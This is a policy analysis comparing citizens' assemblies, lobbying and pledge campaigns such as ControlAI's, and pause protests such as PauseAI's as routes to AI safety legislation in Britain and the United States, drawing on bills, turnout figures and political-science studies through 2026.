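# Citizens' assemblies compared with lobbying and protest as routes to AI safety policy

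## The three routes and the people who favour them

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lottery to reflect the population. They hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and make recommendations. Governments have used assemblies for subjects such as town planning, abortion law and climate change. Since 2023, some political theorists and practitioners have proposed them for artificial intelligence (AI) too, including for decisions about how fast companies may develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems.

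Safety advocates are people and groups who campaign for policy to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including loss of human control. They have mostly briefed lawmakers, collected pledges or protested. Few citizens' assemblies have dealt with AI, so any comparison of the routes has to draw much of its evidence from climate politics and from political science more generally. That evidence may mislead where AI differs from other policy areas, most obviously in how fast it changes.

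### What each route assumes

A theory of change is an account of how people expect an activity to lead, step by step, to the outcome they want. A campaigner who briefs a legislator, for example, assumes that the legislator will accept that the risk is real, say so in public, and vote for a law when one comes up, and that enough other legislators will vote the same way to form a majority. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. Spelling them out also shows what the campaigner thinks the obstacle is, and the groups that want limits on AI disagree about that.

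The insider route means seeking influence through direct contact with lawmakers, officials or companies. According to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), members of the AI safety movement traditionally took this route, working with laboratories, research centres and think tanks, and were cautious about campaigning partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. ControlAI, a campaign group that started its work with British parliamentarians, now also works in North America and Germany. Its *The Direct Institutional Plan* has two steps. The first is to write policies against superintelligence, which the group defines as AI more intelligent than all of humanity combined, and against the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, from ministers and civil servants to journalists, and persuade them to take a stance. The policies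 include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a prohibition on automated AI research, and licences for advanced development. ControlAI expects national laws to come first and a treaty later. Because it wants people to take their stance in public, its briefings overlap with a pledge campaign, which asks lawmakers, candidates or members of the public to sign a stated commitment. On this view, the obstacle has largely been that nobody had properly tried to tell the people in charge. ControlAI (2026) reports a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers.

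The outsider route means seeking influence through public pressure such as protests, marches and mass campaigns. Its best-known demand is a pause in developing more capable frontier AI, either for a time or until developers meet set conditions. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt until people know how to develop such systems safely and under democratic control. The group blames the race among companies and countries to have the most powerful AI, rather than a shortage of worried experts or public support. It argues that a movement must exist before a political opening arises if anyone is to use that opening. Stop AI goes further, seeking a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI through non-violent civil resistance. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, from the campaign If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, calls for a march in Washington and an international treaty. PauseAI UK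 put turnout at a London march in February 2026 at about 300. A movement's more confrontational members may also raise or lower support for its moderates, which political scientists call the radical flank effect.

Backers of citizens' assemblies see a different obstacle. They think too few people make the decisions, and that those few have interests that give others reason to distrust them. They want a parliament or government to put a question to residents, who study it and agree on recommendations. They expect the government to act on these, partly because people who don't face re-election have given it a reason, and some political cover, for a hard decision. Lobbyists and protesters start with a policy they want, but a safety advocate who asks for an assembly gives up control of the answer. The members may recommend a pause, but they may equally recommend faster deployment in hospitals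 and say little about extinction.

### Who wants assemblies on AI

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, has repeatedly argued for citizens' assemblies. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang proposed that a global assembly under the authority of the United Nations agree on the boundaries of AI and that local assemblies write specific policies. Tang was then Taiwan's digital minister, and Sorota was a researcher at the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Futures.

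By September 2026 the proposal had moved closer to the concerns of safety advocates. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay Landemore wrote with Tang, opens with the heads of the leading laboratories, who had just agreed in public that frontier AI development needed pacing. Landemore and Tang argue that neither companies nor governments will slow down without assurance that their rivals are doing the same. They want an assembly that is representative of humanity and independent of companies and governments to help provide that assurance. A month earlier, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore had conceded that the full programme of national assemblies followed by a global one might take more years than are available. She and Tang propose starting with an online consultation through the AI companies' own products, which could produce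 a draft within months.

DemocracyNext is a non-profit institute whose founders developed the deliberative democracy guidance of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. In an undated statement, DemocracyNext says that lottery and deliberation should underpin the governance of AI, but that it has no active project. The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance. Connected by Data is its interim secretariat, and its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute. In September 2026 the campaign was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. In its report, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the campaign asks the organisers of international forums, including the new UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, to create "docking points" at which they would hear and consider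 the results of public deliberations.

Most of these people come from democratic theory and practice rather than AI safety. Landemore sat on the governance committee of a French citizens' convention and advised an OpenAI programme on public input. Their background affects what they want an assembly to achieve. The Citizens' Track hopes for AI that fits a wider range of public interests, more community power over decisions, and stronger accountability. Someone can want all of these and still oppose a pause. Landemore's August essay is blunter: "Doomism and competitiveness anxiety are terrible organizing principles."

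Some AI safety advocates are interested in citizens' assemblies. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates write, describes assemblies as well suited to applying values to collective objectives but badly suited to diagnosing technical incidents, which requires speed and specialist knowledge. A British petition, Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's warning of a 10% to 20% chance that AI leads to human extinction within 30 years.

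### The parts of an assembly

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* counts more than 600 citizens' assemblies held by governments and other bodies. Some are called citizens' juries, panels or councils, depending on their size and country, but they follow much the same steps.

An assembly begins with the commissioning body, which is the parliament, government, company or charity that sets the question and receives the report. The choice of this body is arguably the most important one, since only a body with power over the subject can carry out the members' recommendations. Landemore therefore asks governments for official standing, public money and a commitment to act on the results. A campaign group could pay for an assembly itself, but it would risk being accused of astroturfing, or presenting an organised and funded campaign as spontaneous public feeling. The question also limits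 the answer. When Snohomish County in Washington State convened an assembly on AI, it asked how local government should use the technology, and a question like that gives members little occasion to discuss whether anyone should build superintelligence.

Citizens' assemblies choose their members by lottery, a method called sortition. Organisers usually invite a large random sample and then draw the members from those who accept, adjusting the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Tang recalls that the organisers of a 2024 Taiwanese assembly on fraudulent AI-generated advertisements sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and ended with 447 participants, in groups of ten. The adjustment corrects only for traits that the organisers measure, so people who give up several weekends to discuss policy may still differ from those who decline,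 for instance in how much they trust government.

In the evidence phase, members hear from and question experts, officials and affected groups. Whoever picks these witnesses has considerable influence, particularly on a subject such as AI risk, where specialists disagree about the basic facts. Members then deliberate, mostly in small groups with a facilitator, and draft and vote on proposals. Organisers generally look for broad agreement rather than a bare majority. In Snohomish County, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 residents met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. The assembly then sends its report to the commissioning body, which can adopt, change, reject or ignore the recommendations. This response is known as uptake, and the members have no control over it.

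### How an assembly differs from other ways of asking the public

What sets an assembly apart is that it combines a lottery with time to learn and argue.

| Method | Who takes part | What they do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of the population, often a thousand people or more | Answer fixed questions, alone and within minutes | Percentages |
| Focus group | A handful of people whom a researcher recruits | Discuss their reactions with a moderator | Insight for the client, often private |
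| Referendum | Every eligible voter who turns out | Choose between set options | A decision, binding in some countries |
| Open consultation | Anyone who wishes to respond | Submit their views | A summary of responses |
| Citizens' assembly | Residents whom a lottery selects | Hear evidence and deliberate, usually over several days | Recommendations, usually with reasons |

The contrast with polling matters most to safety advocates, because poll results already favour them. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls, each worded differently, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Figures like these show legislators that people are worried, but not which regulator they would trust or what they would give up for a slowdown. *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*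 (Frazier, 2026) likewise treats polls as only a broad indicator of how the public may judge particular proposals. The weakness of an assembly is that its members, having weighed the trade-offs, may no longer share the opinions of the wider public.

A referendum can also follow an assembly. In Ireland, as Landemore and colleagues noted in 2023, assemblies on marriage equality and abortion led to referendums that changed the constitution. In open consultations, respondents select themselves and well-organised interests can dominate the result. Landemore accepts that even a consultation through chatbots with hundreds of millions of users might reach an unrepresentative part of humanity, and that the resulting document would have limited legitimacy.

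### The political position in December 2026

In the United States, three serious proposals on frontier AI are before Congress, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It comes closest to what advocates of a pause want, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

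Bipartisan support is thin. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bipartisan bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and was meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version. Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control.

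Another pending bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, which is almost exactly what the protesters ask for. In September Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Stanciuc (2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*) found no timetable for a vote on the Hawley, Sanders or Kennedy bills. The Trump administration has rejected calls for a slowdown, though a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

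The British government has put international agreement first. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to agree a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. In the announcement, the government promises to pass a cyber security bill but proposes no bill on frontier AI. In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) had described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

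In principle, there is more room for an assembly in London, where the content of any future law is still undecided, than in Washington, where legislation has already been drafted and its supporters need votes. However, Burnham's announcement makes no provision for an assembly.

For an advocate with limited money and time, the choice of route depends on whether an assembly strengthens lobbying and protest or draws people and funds away from them, and whether it can get a stalled legislature to act. It also depends on what an assembly costs, who would pay, and whether officials think better or worse of activists who call for one.

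## How direct lobbying and pledge campaigns are meant to work

To get an AI safety law passed by lobbying, a campaigner has to meet a lawmaker, tell them something new, win a public commitment, and then turn enough commitments into a bill and the votes to pass it. ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan is the best-documented attempt to do this for superintelligence. In Britain, the group has quickly reached the stage of winning public commitments. Legislators have also introduced measures that ControlAI helped to write, but none has become law.

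### The argument that ignorance is the obstacle

Gabriel Alfour, who originated the plan, explained the reasoning behind it in February 2026. Alfour describes a pipeline of attention, information, persuasion and action, and thinks most AI policy organisations wrongly treat persuasion as the hard step. They therefore guard their respectability and stay within the Overton window, the range of ideas politicians can discuss without embarrassment. Before the campaign began, many experts told ControlAI that politicians could not hear about extinction or binding regulation, and some recommended talking about current issues instead.

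Alfour believes that persuasion is the easiest step, because lawmakers already care about staying alive. Most of them had never heard of superintelligence or of the scientists who think it could cause extinction. Staff send cold emails to politicians and give in-person briefings to those who reply. The evidence Alfour shares most often is a short 2023 statement on extinction risk that company heads and leading academics signed, though Alfour concedes that it is getting old and that the people involved have since been less explicit. Staff then ask each lawmaker for public support and look for something that lawmaker can do, since one representative has little power alone. Alfour would put off discussing practical compromises until every politician has heard the basic case.

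By then ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. Alfour took this as strong evidence that the cautious experts had been wrong.

Several readers were not convinced. One counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 and noted that 33 MPs had just signed a motion calling for restrictions on AI chatbots, so a few dozen signatures might show no more than a general dislike of AI. The same reader looked up five of the MPs at random. One had given a speech on superintelligence, but for the others the reader found either nothing about AI or remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate impact of data centres. The speech also relied on experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Alfour had dismissed that kind of work as a distraction. Another reader argued that information may be enough to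 get lawmakers to sign a vague statement, but that they would have to accept the underlying view of the world to pass a law that stops companies making a great deal of money. Alfour replied that the aim is a sequence of public acts, each harder and more important than the last.

Other readers thought the total was impressive, given that almost no politician had held the position in public. Alfour does seem to be right on the narrower point, since talk of extinction did not stop politicians from engaging. ControlAI's own figures are relevant to the separate question of whether persuasion is easy.

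### What the numbers show

The success rate was at most about 75% (112 supporters divided by 150 briefings), because ControlAI had briefed more than 150 people and some supporters signed without a briefing. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 assessment by lgonza and a co-author, gives better figures. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and they declare the conflict of interest. They report 125 signatories as of 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met its staff, about 48.5% signed.

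At that rate, 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so perhaps 45 or more of the 125 signed by email or before they met anyone. About half of those who heard the case in person and had not yet signed did not go on to sign. Some may have agreed in private but had other reasons to hold back, as ministers do because they have to keep to government policy in public. Even so, this is hard to reconcile with the idea that informing people is nearly all it takes to get them to sign.

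The coalition is a small share of Parliament. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. That makes about 46 of the 650 MPs, or 7%, and a slightly lower share of the House of Lords, assuming it has roughly 800 members. lgonza gives 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but one can get that figure only by including the devolved signatories while leaving their legislatures out of the total.

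The supporters answered a stranger's email about AI, agreed to a meeting and then signed a statement. The less interested dropped out at each stage, so the supporters are not a random sample that could be used to predict how the rest would respond. A commenter on Alfour's argument asked whether ten times the money could bring in 350 MPs, a majority. If the most receptive signed first, each further signature will cost more.

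The number of British supporters may already be levelling off. ControlAI's campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave it as "over 125" in August, and Sobel, a Labour MP who works with the group, used the same figure when announcing a bill for September. But the group may have been slow to update a round number, and by then it had also turned to other countries. It had briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany, and more than 30 Canadian lawmakers had joined.

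lgonza compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others in Britain to judge whether 125 is a lot. The table shows three of the eight alongside ControlAI's, with monthly averages calculated from the totals.

| Campaign | Lawmakers who signed | Time taken | Average per month | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including 32 in devolved legislatures | 16 months | 8 | Debates and proposals, no Act |
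| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 7 | Contributed to the referendum |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years | 4 | No Act by May 2026 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10 | Climate Change Act 2008 |

ControlAI recruited supporters about as fast as the People's Pledge, with around three staff working on Parliament and no existing contacts. The People's Pledge began with a wealthy Labour donor as chairman, a sympathetic press and 61% of the public in favour of a referendum. ControlAI has therefore done well to recruit so quickly with few resources. The table offers weaker evidence that signatures lead to laws. Zero Hour has nearly twice as many supporters as ControlAI but has not secured an Act. The two campaigns that succeeded had strong public feeling behind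 them, and the Big Ask persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Three cases chosen by allies of one campaign can't establish a rule, but they suggest that lawmakers' signatures have more effect when voters are also pressing for change.

### What a pledge commits a lawmaker to

ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a three-paragraph statement. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They praise specialised AI and affirm that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They also call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful systems. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, politicians join by emailing the group, which then displays their names and photographs.

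The text does not commit a signatory to a particular bill, vote or date. It also does not mention a ban on developing superintelligence, although that is central to the Direct Institutional Plan, so a signatory could vote against a ban and argue that regulation would be enough. Labour promised binding regulation in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the party to keep its promise. lgonza classes signing as a high level of commitment. That seems generous, though signing was bolder in December 2024, when only one sitting legislator anywhere had signed a statement on AI extinction risk.

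A more exact pledge would be easier to check but still not binding. Before the 2010 general election, the National Union of Students asked parliamentary candidates to promise to vote against any increase in university tuition fees. Many Liberal Democrat candidates signed, including their leader, Nick Clegg. The party then entered a coalition government, and 28 of its 57 MPs voted for an increase that December, while 21 voted against. No court enforces such a promise, but voters can. The party kept only eight seats in 2015, although it had also lost support for other reasons. Students could tell which MPs had broken their word because the pledge specified a vote and that vote took place, whereas ControlAI's statement doesn't specify one. Campaigners can also ask members of the public for a pledge, such as to march if enough others agree to, but a lawmaker's pledge is useful mainly for influencing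 later votes.

### What the supporters did next

ControlAI's signatories also took part in two House of Lords debates in January 2026. In the first, Lord Fairfax urged the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and push for an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In the second, on an international moratorium, Lord Hunt thanked ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament. One speaker recalled Baroness Warnock's committee on in vitro fertilisation, which proposed a limit on embryo research long before scientists could reach it. One of Alfour's critics was unimpressed because the Lords has limited power and debates several subjects every sitting day.

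The campaign came closest to changing the law with an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel drafted it with help from ControlAI and tabled it in March with 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, including the signatories John McDonnell and Sir Desmond Swayne. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. The amendment would have let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, if a compromise of important networks posed a catastrophic risk. Operators would have had to install the equipment needed to obey such an order and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would have had to report to Parliament every six months on possible causes of an AI emergency, including superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill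 Switch Amendment* suggests the amendment's definition of superintelligence could have been the first in any law.

MPs debated Sobel's amendment on 16 June. According to Hansard (2026), the minister expressed sympathy but declined to accept it, saying the bill already let the government direct regulated bodies when a threat to their networks endangered national security. A direction could, for example, require a body to "cease using and isolate an AI model". This reply addressed the request for a power to give orders, but not the request for the equipment and drills needed to carry them out. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three amendments MPs voted on that day, which did not include Sobel's. All three lost. The Commons then passed the bill without the AI clause. Because MPs did not vote on the clause itself, the proceedings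 did not show how many signatories would have defied their party to support it.

When the bill reached the Lords, two of ControlAI's best-known supporters, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones, tabled amendments on AI. They proposed adding AI products and services to the digital services the bill regulates, to find out whether the government thought the existing definition covered them (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)). Lord Clement-Jones also sought standards, inspection and enforcement powers for the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models (UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*). Both peers had worked on technology regulation for years before ControlAI wrote to anyone, so they might well have tabled these amendments without signing.

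In September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. It would make developing superintelligence in Britain a crime, restrict the technologies that lead to it and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law because it lacks government support and parliamentary time. On the day Sobel presented the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it, though officials were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Two months earlier, when peers asked about AI legislation, the minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", which was quite different from what the signatories had asked for (Westminster Brief's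 *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

Alfour's sequence of increasingly difficult acts exists in practice, but a small group of members has carried out most of it. In the British system, backbenchers can put a subject on the agenda fairly easily. To pass a law against the government's wishes, they need a majority in the Commons, and to change the government's mind, they need the support of either a minister or many of the government's own MPs.

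American legislators can introduce bills more freely, but those bills still need votes. In about nine months, ControlAI used the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee to meet 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on artificial superintelligence that would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) considered the bill unlikely to pass because the Republican majority had struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

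### Whether contact changes votes

ControlAI did not randomly select the lawmakers it briefed, so its record can't show what they would have done without a briefing. Political scientists have dealt with this problem by persuading advocacy groups to contact a randomly chosen subset of legislators. None of their experiments concerned AI, and all took place in American legislatures, where members vote against their party more often than British MPs do.

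For *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Daniel Bergan randomly selected which New Hampshire legislators would receive emails from supporters of health groups campaigning for smoke-free workplaces. The emails raised the likelihood of a favourable vote by roughly 20 percentage points. The setting probably contributed to this very large effect, because New Hampshire legislators are paid $100 a year and have no personal staff, and a handful of messages can stand out. In Bergan and Richard Cole's *Call Your Legislator* (2015), constituents telephoned a random selection of Michigan's 148 state legislators about an anti-bullying bill, which made support about 12 percentage points more likely. However, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer reported no effect from four experiments in two state legislatures in *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023).

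The positive results come from messages that constituents sent about one bill shortly before a vote, so they support ControlAI's email tool, which lets people write to their own representatives, more than its briefings. Even for the email tool, the return looks modest. British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Opposition also matters. Few companies cared much about an anti-bullying bill in Michigan, but some of the world's richest firms would lose money from a ban on superintelligence.

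Joshua Kalla and David Broockman studied the first step, getting a meeting, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. Offices were randomly assigned to learn either that the visitors were donors or only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew about the donations. The study measured who got a meeting, not what the meeting achieved, but it suggests that richer interests have an advantage before anyone has made an argument.

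### The opposition's access and money

In Britain the AI industry concentrates on ministers, who control most legislation. In official transparency records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings with AI companies and their allies, against about one with ControlAI. In the department responsible for AI policy, industry voices outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings there, more than all non-industry groups combined. A meeting doesn't prove influence, and the comparison with ControlAI is uneven because it had aimed at backbenchers. But the gap helps explain how a campaign could win over 46 MPs without changing government policy much.

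American companies can also spend on elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it opposes candidates it considers hostile to AI development. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. For a legislator thinking of signing a pledge, the prospect of a well-funded opponent may matter more than anything in a briefing, and a safety group that only briefs has nothing comparable to offer or threaten.

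### Gains that governments later reversed

Insiders have won policy changes. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. Safety researchers had argued for such measures, though many other interests also shaped the order. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

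Laws have proved harder to pass than executive orders, but also harder to undo. Safety groups co-sponsored California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after heavy lobbying by technology companies. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 but later postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, until December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter more to safety advocates, had already begun to apply in August 2025. Trump could cancel Biden's order by himself, but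 European governments and the European Parliament had to agree on an amending law to postpone part of the Act.

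## How pause protests are meant to work

Organisers of a pause protest expect it to change policy in stages. A march or hunger strike attracts journalists, their coverage gets more people thinking about the risk, and some of those people join. The organisers can then point to a body of voters who care about the issue, and officials or company heads act to win their support or avoid their anger. The protests of 2025 and 2026 got into the news even when few people came. Their role in the later stages is harder to establish, because AI was alarming people for other reasons at the same time.

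### The protest record

Only two people came to PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). PauseAI forbids its members to break the law, while Stop AI is more confrontational. Stop AI's members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco office and faced criminal charges for it. Stop AI (2025) also announced a two-hour protest outside the office that July with the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!"

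In September 2025 a handful of activists in California, Britain and India went on hunger strike. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, fasted outside Anthropic's office for about a month, and Michaël Trazzi fasted outside Google DeepMind's for a week. They addressed the companies, whereas hunger strikers usually address a government. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Trazzi says that a small, brief PauseAI protest had been frustrating, and that pressuring a company takes "coming every day" and "actually being annoying".

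Trazzi went on to organise Stop the AI Race, which wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to pausing frontier development if all the others credibly do the same. In March the group marched between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups at the next march, in July (*Michael Trazzi's Quick takes*). The writer Robin Sloan would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but admired the group's demand as one that companies could conceivably meet (2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). In September the group called on San Francisco's mayor and supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. Its supporters also rallied that month outside Dreamforce, a software conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race'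 rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

Irreplaceable is a broader American coalition. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists founded it in August, and on 20 October it held a walkout in 50 cities and on college campuses to call for a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). The partners listed in its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* range from Stop the AI Race to National Nurses United and the Women's March.

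In London, PauseAI UK marched on company offices in February and on Downing Street in November. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, describes the November crowd as mostly young and calling for a treaty to pause the training of the most advanced models. Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* mentions a placard about the stupidest way to die. Two weeks later, Extinction Rebellion and the campaign group Pull the Plug led the March Against the Machines to Downing Street. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reported that the marchers' demands included controls on data centres.

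| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | PauseAI UK, London | more than 300 | Ciudad CCS |
| 21 March | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | dozens | Campbell |
| 11 July | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | low hundreds | Sloan |
| 17 September | Stop the AI Race, San Francisco | about two dozen | Torrez |
| 20 October | Irreplaceable, at OpenAI's office only | about two dozen | KQED |
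| 21 November | PauseAI UK, London | nearly 1,000 | Ciudad CCS |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines, London | hundreds | Mills |

These are rough estimates, and Anadolu reported only hundreds of people at the November march. PauseAI UK's marches probably grew, perhaps threefold in nine months, while the San Francisco protests stayed small. Even 1,000 people is a small turnout for a national demonstration in London. Hundreds of thousands marched there in February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

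### From a march to a constituency

PauseAI UK's biggest gain in supporters followed news it did not create. Foot reported in September that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days, after stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) also linked that month's protest at Downing Street to a warning from an Anthropic researcher. This fits PauseAI's argument that a movement has to exist before an opportunity arises, since the group already had a name and a sign-up page when people became frightened. It is weaker evidence that marches create public attention. Signing up is also much easier than marching. If at least 20,000 people joined in September, no more than one in 20 of them came to the November march.

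Turnout can matter in itself. In *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared American districts where it rained on the day of the first large Tea Party rallies, in April 2009, with dry ones. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics, which makes the comparison close to an experiment. Dry districts had bigger rallies and cast more Republican votes in 2010, and their representatives voted more conservatively. But the Tea Party had sympathetic television coverage and a major party to work through, which the pause movement lacks.

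The pause movement has also struggled to attract people who do not already follow the subject. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the March crowd in San Francisco as mostly men and nearly all white, with signs that few outsiders would understand. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among worries about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First therefore thinks that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will draw crowds.

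The turnout figures don't clearly support McCoy's view. PauseAI UK's march for a pause seems to have been at least as large as the march two weeks later, which had a wider list of complaints. Nurses, climate groups and students backed the October walkout, but about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI. Holding it on a Tuesday may have reduced attendance, and the walkout was spread across 50 cities, so its total turnout was certainly larger.

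### What companies and officials did in response

Stop The AI Race points to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause, which had been the main demand of the protest outside DeepMind four months earlier. By July the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, had written that it expected the company would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so. Trazzi objected that the statement did not commit Anthropic to doing this.

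These statements are close to what the protesters asked for, but the protests may not have caused them. Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk long before anyone fasted outside the office. A company also risks little by making a conditional promise while nobody can check whether its rivals have stopped. If every company promised to pause once the others did, each could go on building while it waited. The Anthropic Institute said it would help develop ways to verify a pause, which would do more to bring one about than another promise. The protesters ask for promises anyway because, they argue, it is easier to hold a company to a public promise than to private sympathy. *You should come to the AI protest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, appeals to the companies' staff by presenting marching as support for a goal that their employer has hinted at without committing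 to it.

Nine days after the November march, Burnham called for human control of AI but not for a pause, and the government had already refused to back a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI UK got a more direct response with an insider method, an open letter it organised in August 2025 in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI now trains its members in both protest and lobbying. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes how its 2026 conference combined sign-making and a protest with lobbying lessons and meetings.

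### A pledge to march if enough others do

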